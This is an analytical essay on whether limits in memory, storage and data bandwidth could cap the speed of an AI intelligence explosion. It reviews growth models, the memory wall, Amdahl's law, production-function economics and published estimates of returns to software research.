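# Could slow growth in memory, storage and bandwidth cap the speed of an intelligence explosion?

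## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI research enough that capability grows at an increasing rate. Better systems do better research, which yields still better systems. This research requires physical equipment as well as ideas: processors for computation, memory for data in use, storage for other data, and links to move data between them. Factories can add memory, storage and data links only at limited rates. If every improvement in AI requires more of them, AI can improve no faster than their supply allows. The question is whether this limit is real and, if so, how tight it is.

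The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, but he gave no equation or rate for it. He had already predicted an "explosive" development in science once machines could redesign themselves, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). A note in that paper defines the word as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", so the forecast concerns speed rather than infinite growth.

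### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Later writers expressed the idea mathematically, using kinds of growth that behave very differently. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, as compound interest does. In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Singular growth is an extreme form of super-exponential growth in which the modelled quantity passes every finite level before some finite date t*. The simplest formula with this property is 1/(t* − t), which grows without limit as t approaches t*. The table sets t* at year 5 and scales the formula so that all three columns start at 1.

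| Year | Exponential (doubles every year) | Super-exponential but never infinite (×2, then ×4, then ×8...) | Singular: 5/(5 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 5 |
| 4.9 | 30 | about 22,500 | 50 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 | no finite value |

In the singular column, the first doubling takes two and a half years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit inside five years. But the singular column is the lowest of the three for nearly all of that time. It overtakes the exponential column about two months before year 5, and the middle column only in about the last eighty minutes. Other constants would change those dates, but knowing whether a curve ever reaches infinity is little help in predicting its height on a given day.

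One of the first mathematical models of the loop was singular, meaning that its equations reach infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when the community of computer scientists is its normal size, and that a larger community speeds up the doubling in proportion. He then added a constant yearly budget for buying artificial computer scientists. More scientists make computing cheaper sooner, and cheaper computing lets the budget buy more scientists. If one year's budget could, at starting prices, buy enough artificial scientists to match the whole human community, the equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that budget, they take 21.51 years.

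Solomonoff wrote that infinite results like this usually mean the equations stop being valid before the infinite point, and he identified the continued exponential fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but still thought a hundredfold gain very likely within about eleven years on a middling budget. In an afterthought, he also assumed that all parts of a large intelligent machine would have very rapid access to one another, which would make it far more productive than a group of people who have to talk. Anyone who argues from bandwidth has to deny that the parts would have such rapid access.

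The loop also has a generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot be singular unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Slow data transfer matters partly because it could keep the generation time from shrinking.

### How a computer keeps and moves data

A processor can do arithmetic only on data that has reached it. The fastest memory shares the chip's limited area with the arithmetic circuits, so its capacity is small. The rest of the data is stored in larger, slower layers, and hardware and software are designed to copy it closer shortly before the processor needs it.

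In most AI accelerators (the processors that train and run AI models), the next layer out is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. The server's ordinary working memory is the layer after that. Both consist of DRAM, the standard kind of memory chip, and lose their contents when the power goes off. Flash drives and magnetic disks count as storage because they keep their contents without power. The figures below are a rough guide to data-centre equipment of the mid-2020s, rounded to orders of magnitude, and particular products can differ from them by a factor of several.

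| Layer | Capacity | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | tens to hundreds of megabytes per chip | tens of terabytes per second | a few to a few hundred nanoseconds |
| HBM | hundreds of gigabytes per accelerator | several terabytes per second or more | several hundred nanoseconds |
| Ordinary memory | around a terabyte or more per server | hundreds of gigabytes per second | about 100 nanoseconds |
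| Flash drive | several to over 100 terabytes | around 10 gigabytes per second | about 100 microseconds |
| Hard disk | around 30 terabytes | around 0.3 gigabytes per second | about 10 milliseconds |

Capacity is how many bytes a layer holds. Bandwidth is how many bytes per second it can deliver, and latency is the delay before the requested data begin to arrive. Any of these can be the limit while the others are ample. A model that needs 400 gigabytes will not fit in 200 gigabytes of HBM, however fast the HBM is. Reading all 200 gigabytes once at 5 terabytes per second takes 40 milliseconds. The initial delay is less than a microsecond, so bandwidth determines almost all of that time.

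A program that makes a million small reads in sequence, each depending on the result of the last, takes a tenth of a second with ordinary memory, at 100 nanoseconds a read. With a hard disk it takes nearly three hours, although it reads only a few megabytes of data. More bandwidth would not make the program faster. Buyers pay for HBM's higher bandwidth, but it is no faster than ordinary memory at returning a single read.

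Spending money on more hardware helps most with capacity, less with bandwidth, and rarely with latency. A second disk doubles the capacity and, if both disks read at once, the total bandwidth. But adding hardware only partly solves a bandwidth shortage, because the pieces still have to exchange data. A second disk doesn't reduce latency, which is partly due to distance. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and signals in a wire are slower.

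Good had noticed something close to this in 1965. He estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the time could already store that many without much difficulty. Finding the right one quickly was harder, and he thought it would probably take a machine with a very large number of parts working in parallel. He also proposed giving the machine a large, comparatively slow supplementary information store, because it would add little to the total cost.

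### Where the worry came from

Engineers worried about moving data long before anyone used that worry to argue against an intelligence explosion. Kruger (2008), in a talk at the Hot Chips conference, traced it to the computer scientist John Backus, who in 1977 complained of a "von Neumann bottleneck", the narrow channel between a processor and its memory. McKee (2003) quoted a 1989 warning from the computer scientist John Ousterhout that memory bandwidth was falling relative to processor speed and would limit future machines.

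The phrase that stuck was "memory wall", the widening gap between processor speed and the speed at which memory can supply data. It owes its currency to a five-page note by Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*. Their reasoning starts from the average time a processor waits for a piece of data. A small fast memory on the chip, the cache, answers a share p of requests in time t_c. The remaining requests go out to DRAM and take the longer time t_m:

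average time = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

Even a perfect cache misses the first time a program touches a location, so p never quite reaches 1. Wulf and McKee assume that 1% of accesses miss, that DRAM starts out four times slower than cache, and that DRAM speed improves by 7% a year and processor speed by 80%. t_m therefore grows every year when measured in processor cycles, and the misses come to dominate the average access time, which is 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. In most programs at least one instruction in five refers to memory, so once the average passes five cycles, memory alone determines how long the program takes. From that point the whole computer improves only as fast as its memory, which at 7% a year means doubling in speed once a decade.

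This claim is about latency. The authors said that DRAM capacity was still plentiful and asked whether designers could trade some of it for speed. A separate argument is needed to show a shortage of capacity.

They also expected to be "probably wrong too", since thirty years of predictions that computer progress would end had all failed because of some unstated assumption. In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl identified one such assumption in their argument, that the miss rate is fixed. The number of first-time misses depends on how much memory a program accesses and hardly at all on how many instructions it runs, so a long job over modest data spends little of its time waiting for memory. Programmers can also rearrange their software to miss less often. Ertl accepts that the gap in speed is real but rejects the conclusion that it must eventually limit every program, and he seems to be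 right. How much slow memory hurts performance depends on the workload, so it matters what AI workloads look like.

Processor speed did not keep rising by 80% a year either. After the mid-2000s chip makers turned to putting several cores on one chip, which made bandwidth more of a constraint because the cores share memory. In 2006 a blogger who signs as joe generalised from this in *Bandwidth as a natural limiting factor for technological evolution*, hypothesising that information technologies evolve until the bandwidth between their parts limits their performance. His other example was the hard disk. A 750-gigabyte disk that reads 0.075 gigabytes per second takes about 10,000 seconds to read in full. A 30-terabyte disk holds forty times as much and, at the round figures given above, takes ten times as long to read, about 100,000 seconds (more than a day). The post is only a few hundred words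 long, has no worked-out model, and never mentions a singularity.

The worry also came from disk storage. For decades, the number of bits that fit on a given area of disk rose so steadily that the trend was named Kryder's law, after Moore's law for transistors, but the gains slowed in the 2010s. The slowdown showed that disk density improves at its own pace, although many people had treated it as part of the general advance of computing.

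No one person seems to have originated the argument that such limits would hold back an intelligence explosion. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, raised an early explicit version as a question to the Extropy email list, under the title "Limiting factors of intelligence explosion speeds". Loosemore and Goertzel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, date it to 19 January 2011. Sandberg asked what mainly limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and proposed seven candidates. Four concern money, experiments and software. The other three are available hardware, bandwidth and "lightspeed lags", meaning latency. He did not list memory or storage separately. The copy of *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, reproduces the list. Loosemore and Goertzel judge all seven unlikely to be significant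 bottlenecks, so the objection entered the literature largely through people who rejected it.

Since then the argument has appeared in scattered forms. A 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, gave two reasons to doubt runaway exponential growth. The first is that people stop paying for more storage once they have enough. The author had filled a 270-megabyte disk in the 1990s but had little worry about filling a 500-gigabyte one bought in 2013. The second is that when several technologies have to advance together, the combined result is likely to fall short of the projection for any one of them. The first reason depends on home users, who are different customers from AI developers. The second is closer to the current argument that fast processors are of little use without memory and links to match.

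### Finite is not the same as slow

The argument from slow growth in memory, storage and bandwidth may be making either of two claims. The first is that growth cannot be infinite. This claim needs very little evidence, because if each gain in capability takes at least some fixed amount of additional memory, and the world has finite memory at any date, then capability is also finite at every date. Few people dispute it. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and Solomonoff rejected the infinity in his own equations.

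The second claim, that growth will be slow, does not follow from the first. The numbers in the middle column of the growth table are all finite, yet they reach 32,768 after five years. Even an AI industry that grew only as fast as its memory supply would grow a thousandfold in ten years if that supply doubled annually. To show that growth will be slow as well as finite, one has to show that capability cannot get far ahead of the hardware it runs on, and that the supply of that hardware cannot speed up by much.

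## The case that memory and bandwidth cap the pace

Nobody seems to have written the whole argument down in one place, but its scattered versions fit together as three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI research needs memory, storage and data movement.
2. Nothing fully replaces them. Past some point, more thinking cannot make up for a shortage.
3. Their supply grows at a limited rate, even while AI is improving fast.
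4. So an intelligence explosion cannot outpace that supply for long.

The first premise mostly describes how AI models run. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to be stored in memory, and the processor has to fetch them before it can use them. An online post, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, gives figures for Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters needs at least twenty H100s to hold it. The chip can do about 3,000 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers, but it can fetch only about 3 trillion bytes a second. Part of its arithmetic capacity goes unused unless it does roughly a thousand operations on each byte it fetches.

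The argument depends most on its second premise, which must be that a given amount of memory supports only a limited amount of research output, whatever else is added. The weaker premise that research would stop without memory doesn't imply a cap. Suppose research output were the square root of cognitive work times memory. There would be no output without memory, but with memory held fixed, a hundred times as much cognitive work would still give ten times the output, and unlimited cognitive work would give unlimited output.

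### When extra thinking stops helping

Economists express this with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. Let X be cognitive work, meaning the thinking that people and AI systems put into AI research. Let M be memory, standing in for storage and bandwidth as well, and let Y be research output per year. The production function with constant elasticity of substitution is

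Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much cognitive work counts relative to memory. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1, the formula multiplies the inputs, as in the square-root example. Above 1, enough cognitive work can make up for having no memory.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks as X grows. If X grows without limit, that term vanishes and leaves

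Y → (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × M

Because the factor in front of M is constant, output approaches a fixed multiple of memory, and its long-run growth rate equals memory's, however fast X grows. Even if cognitive work became infinite on some finite date, output on that date would still be a fixed multiple of M.

Equal weights and σ = 0.5 make ρ equal to −1, and the formula reduces to

Y = 2XM/(X + M)

When X and M are both 1, output is 1. Raising X to 9 with M still at 1 gives 1.8, and raising it to 99 gives 1.98. Even unlimited cognitive work can at most double output if memory doesn't grow. In the table below, memory doubles and cognitive work grows tenfold every year.

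| Year | Cognitive work X | Memory M | Output Y | Y's growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3.33 | ×3.33 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 7.69 | ×2.31 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 15.87 | ×2.06 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 | 31.95 | ×2.01 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 32 | 63.98 | ×2.00 |

Over the five years, cognitive work grows 100,000-fold and output grows 64-fold. If cognitive work had only kept pace with memory, output would have grown 32-fold. The extra cognitive work therefore raises output by slightly less than a factor of two, and nearly all of that gain comes in the first two years.

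The words "for long" in the conclusion matter because the table starts with memory already fairly scarce. If M instead starts at 10 and X at 1, output starts at 1.82 and its ceiling is 20, so cognitive work alone could raise output up to about elevenfold. The ceiling also rises steeply as σ approaches 1, so later estimates of σ matter a great deal.

Real research has more than two inputs. If the formula has many inputs and σ is below 1, the slowest-growing input determines the long-run pace. Memory capacity, storage and bandwidth then need separate terms, because a surplus of one may not relieve a shortage of another. Memory therefore caps the explosion only if no other input, such as electricity, grows more slowly.

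### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a version of the same point about time, Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share s of a job's running time cannot shrink, and everything else runs k times faster, then

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

If a research cycle takes 100 days and 20 of them are spent moving data, making everything else ten times faster shortens the cycle to 28 days. Making everything else a hundred times faster shortens it to 20.8 days. Even if everything else took no time, the 20 days of data movement would remain, so the cycle can speed up at most fivefold.

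Amdahl's formula is identical to the production function at σ = 0.5, with the weight on memory equal to the share of time spent moving data. A share of one half gives the doubling in the worked case. So σ is 0.5 when the steps run one after another and none can substitute for another. If the machine can move data while it calculates, the cycle lasts only as long as the longer of the two jobs. It would then start at 80 days and fall to 20, a fourfold gain.

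Amdahl's law gives the limit for a particular way of doing the work, so it treats the 20 days as fixed. Researchers may find another way. Halving the data moved or doubling the bandwidth would cut the minimum time to 10 days and double the maximum speed-up.

A minimum cycle time does count against singular growth, which, as Ord showed, needs the generation time to shrink towards zero. It does much less to keep growth slow. If each cycle doubled capability, a 100-day cycle would give about a thirteenfold gain in a year. Because the gains compound, a cycle five times faster, at 20 days, would give about a 300,000-fold gain.

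### Weak links in the economy

The economic version of the case comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which models an economy as a large number of tasks that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1). The paper calls this a "weak link" production function. Once something becomes very cheap in such an economy, having more of it adds little to total output, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential but hard to improve". The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand.

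Aghion and colleagues then ask what happens if a superintelligence appears and raises productivity to infinity in some share of tasks. Those tasks drop out of the formula, as X did above, and the remaining ones determine output. They point out that computing speed rose by a factor of about 10^11 between Colossus, a British codebreaking machine of 1943, and a leading supercomputer of 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate over that period. Power plants made only modest gains in efficiency, and a law of physics, Carnot's theorem, limits how much further they can improve. They conclude that if the remaining tasks are hard to improve radically, output cannot become infinite and may not grow much. But growth could still accelerate, they add, if machines could do all the remaining tasks cheaply and those tasks improved somewhat.

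None of their examples concerns computer memory. Their example of an input that improves very fast is computation, and their slow inputs are power generation and whatever else natural laws constrain. The memory argument applies the same reasoning inside the computer, where arithmetic is the fast input and data movement the slow one. The mathematics still applies because it works for any set of inputs, but their evidence, which covers a century of power plants and national income, doesn't show how easily AI researchers can replace memory with ingenuity.

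Their models also show when the cap could fail. If σ = 1, output can become infinite in finite time even when machines do only some of the tasks, provided they do enough of them. If σ is below 1, this requires full automation and a capital stock that grows through reinvested output, so that nothing essential stays scarce. Memory chips and the factories that make them are capital too, so the case for a memory cap has to include a reason why they can't multiply in the same way. The third premise is meant to provide that reason.

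In later work by economists, weak links still limit growth, but they are mostly human. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a draft marked preliminary, fits a task-based model to American data and finds that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti project output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the typical bottleneck is human judgement, such as deciding which matrix a fast computer should invert.

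Those projections cover the whole economy, including haircuts and house-building, so they are weak evidence about how fast AI itself could improve. In an earlier blog post, Coey (2025) pointed out that overall growth can stagnate while broad sectors change radically, and AI research could be one of those sectors.

### Bottlenecks inside the machine

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Bottlenecks are one of his five objections.

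He credits the reasoning to Aghion and colleagues but applies it to algorithms. An algorithm has search, computation and storage processes, and it can run no faster than the slowest of them. He writes that if nine-tenths of the processes speed up and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm becomes only ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law, though he doesn't name it, and the tenfold limit holds only if the processes that cannot speed up take a tenth of the running time. If they take 1%, the limit is a hundredfold.

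Thorstad mentions storage as one of three kinds of step, but he doesn't claim that it is the slow one. For hardware, he lists mining, factory construction, capital equipment and energy, and says nobody should expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. That seems right, but it rules out only the most abrupt kind of growth.

Thorstad mentions memory in a different objection, that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. He infers that rapid growth in AI might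 need "unfathomably fast growth" in memory and computing speed. If so, the production function overestimates capability, which would grow more slowly than memory instead of keeping up with it.

How much this shows depends on the units. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and 400 extra points mean roughly tenfold better odds against the same opponent, so a steady gain in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad reasonably asks defenders of the singularity to say what they mean by a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but anyone who says that intelligence grows slowly should also explain what they mean by slow growth.

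One reader of *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of the paper, welcomed the discussion of bottlenecks as a topic that people often dismiss, but thought the best case for an explosion rested on the price of research labour. If AI research makes the equivalent of a researcher-year cheap fast enough, the amount of effective research could grow hyperbolically, toward a singularity. Cheaper research labour increases X in the production function, but with σ below 1 this does not raise the ceiling. The reader's argument therefore works only if cheap labour can also reduce the amount of memory needed.

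### Those who name memory

The most direct mention of slowing progress in memory and storage is one sentence in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023), posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2023. Hartmann has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and says he has little experience with AI safety. In discussing compute, one of five constraints the post covers, he writes that the cost of memory and storage fell exponentially for most of the last fifty years and that "we're reaching the limits of that already". He doesn't develop the point and uses it mainly as further evidence that Moore's law is fading.

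Hartmann's evidence is about the price of memory, but M in the production function is a quantity. If the price stops falling, buyers can still get twice as much memory by spending twice as much. Slower price declines therefore limit the quantity only if spending doesn't rise enough to compensate, and AI developers have been willing to spend a lot. Supporting the third premise requires figures for how much memory the industry makes and how fast it can increase production, which this report covers later with the measured growth rates.

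Hartmann also argues that a single constraint is enough to rule out exponential growth, because anyone who predicts it has to claim that there are no constraints at all. That is true of growth that never ends. But he goes much further and concludes that AI will probably level off at something like a very intelligent human who can keep all of human knowledge in their head. The price of memory doesn't imply a limit at that level. A commenter agreed that growth would eventually flatten into an S-shape but expected it to plateau far above human level.

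Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the AI institute Ai2, puts more weight on data movement. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues from "the physical reality of computation". In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of FirstMark's podcast, he pointed to diminishing returns and the movement of data in memory, and claimed that GPUs, the chips behind most AI work, won't improve meaningfully. Dan Fu of the company Together AI replied that developers could still make fuller use of the chips they have. The two positions are compatible. If processors spend much of their time waiting for data, better software could recover some of that time even if the hardware stopped improving.

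### How fast growth could be under the cap

Even if all three premises hold and σ is well below 1, we need a growth rate for memory to work out the speed limit. If memory quadruples every year, growth capped at that rate is about a thousandfold in five years and a millionfold in ten. Thorstad notes that a quantity doubling every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he regards such growth as often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Fourfold annual growth takes a quarter of that time, and most people who lived through it would call it an explosion, even though it would never reach infinity in a finite time.

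There is a further gap between research output and capability. Y is the research done in a year, whereas capability accumulates from one year to the next. Aghion and colleagues model the accumulation by multiplying each year's research input by A^φ, where A is the stock of ideas so far and φ says how much past ideas help or hinder finding new ones. A negative φ means that ideas get harder to find. If A stands for AI capability and research output has already settled at a fixed multiple of memory, a fourfold yearly rise in memory has very different long-run effects depending on φ:

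| φ | What capability does when memory quadruples every year |
|---|---|
| −1 | doubles every year |
| 0 | quadruples every year |
| 0.5 | grows sixteenfold every year |
| 1 | grows at a rate that itself quadruples every year, but stays finite |
| above 1 | reaches infinity at a finite date |

In the table's last row, growth reaches a singularity even though memory caps research output throughout. Few people would defend that value of φ, and Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that innovation is getting harder, which points to low values. But the table shows that a cap on research output doesn't by itself limit capability to memory's growth rate. That limit holds only if φ is zero or lower, or if each increase in capability takes proportionately more memory to run. The second condition fails if researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of bytes.

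## The case that better software gets round the limit

If a new version of an AI model does the same work with half the hardware, its owner can run twice as many copies without adding chips or memory. If the copies do AI research, the extra ones can help find the next improvement.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes this case at length. Eth and Davidson define a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating on a constant stock of hardware. They begin at the point where AI systems can do every task in AI research. This AI workforce would be large from the start, because training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. They estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model of early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

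### More researchers on the same hardware

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, the useful AI work that a fixed stock of hardware yields, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each doubling takes a quarter less time, and software efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. But if every doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

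The usual mathematical version replaces papers with continuous growth. Let A be software efficiency and C the stock of hardware. AI labour is C × A, and efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = k × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to more researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With C fixed, the powers of A combine:

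dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises with efficiency, so growth accelerates.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, because new ideas get harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7%, and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.5 years. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The table shows how many years each case takes to reach a given gain in efficiency.

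| | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (singular) | 3.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| λ = β (exponential) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 (slowing) | 7.0 | 21 | 49 |

Aghion and colleagues write φ for 1 − β. When memory capped research output, growth became singular only if φ was above 1. In the first row φ is 0.5, but growth is still singular because the research workforce now grows along with A.

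Many papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Others use r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 in the same cases, but their values differ (1.2 and 1.1 in the example), so estimates are easy to misread. From here on, r is the ratio. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also uses the ratio, and states that with research fully automated and compute constant, efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if and only if r is above 1.

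The ratio r alone doesn't determine how fast efficiency grows. Eth and Davidson draw their curves with λ = 1 and a first doubling of one month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in under three months. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Eth and Davidson call the second case a "fizzle", yet efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in ten months. The example with r = 1.2 and a six-month first doubling counts as an explosion, but efficiency only about triples in the same time. So finding that r is below 1 would not show that progress will be slow, at least in the first year.

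### What the data give for r

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson rely most on an image recognition analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Using the number of publishing authors to measure effort, Epoch AI gives a central estimate of 1.4 for r, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4.

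Eth and Davidson then adjust for two things such figures miss. Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements made after the main training run add to the gains from better training, and measures of efficiency don't capture new capabilities. They think each of these might double r, and settle on a range of roughly 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical gains came while researchers had more and more hardware to experiment on. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range has 1 in the middle. They put the probability of a software explosion between 30% and 60% if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts it at about 50%.

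In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a new estimate and compares it with earlier ones by Davidson and Houlden, by Erdil and colleagues, and by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Central r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | cost of running models, training efficiency |
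| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |

Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. It is also the most relevant of the earlier estimates, since language models are the most likely basis for automated researchers. But it also comes from years when compute was growing fast.

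Even if r is below 1 in software, growth might still be explosive if other parts of the economy join the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many sectors, where research in one makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research. Growth is explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This is a case for an explosion, but not for one on fixed hardware, because a loop that runs through the wider economy depends on how fast factories can build things.

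### Cheaper work and new tasks

In the basic model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. A fixed number of people do the remaining tasks, and tasks substitute poorly for one another.

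An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop being enough, because the tasks still done by humans limit overall progress. Capability gains alone don't suffice either, since they spread the same compute over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

Tadepalli bases his estimate of capability returns on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the spread of task lengths in research work and gets capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is the tighter constraint. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold, which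 gives the return of 1.07 in the table. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulated draws. He warns that this figure is the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

His efficiency figure averages four sources that disagree widely. Three give gains of roughly 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The fourth is a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except about 2.6-fold of it depended on scale, meaning that the innovations helped more as training compute grew. If only the scale-independent part counted, r would be about 0.1 and the explosion would never start. That is surely too pessimistic, since researchers with a large fixed data centre could still discover new methods that work well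 at its size. But the study gives some support to Eth and Davidson's worry that past researchers were picking the easy gains at each new scale of hardware. On fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale.

Tadepalli also says that compute in his model means only the hardware that runs automated researchers. The model leaves out the compute used to train new systems or run experiments, so it can't show when a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's method counts experiment compute as a research input alongside staff. With that method, research inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year, and Tadepalli's figure for efficiency returns falls from 1.07 to 0.80.

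### Experiments, training runs and coordination

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage of compute for experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could design experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. Some work, such as improving prompts, needs few large experiments.

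They concede that the first reply is weaker if useful tests have to use systems nearly as capable as the best ones, because the tests would then grow with the systems and the number that fit on the hardware might not rise. How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace compute. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, software progress would never exceed about six times today's speed if research labour replaces compute only as well as labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing.

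Training takes time as well as compute. Training a leading model takes months, and if every generation needed a run that long, the time between generations could not shrink towards zero. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long. But gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models more capable. Davidson estimates that retraining would multiply the time from full automation to superhuman AI by between one and three.

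Training runs are harder to shorten than the arithmetic suggests. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some of the computations in a run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra compute lets developers run more experiments side by side, but it doesn't speed up a chain of dependent steps. On fixed hardware, researchers can shorten a run only by finding a way to train with fewer steps in sequence or less work at each step.

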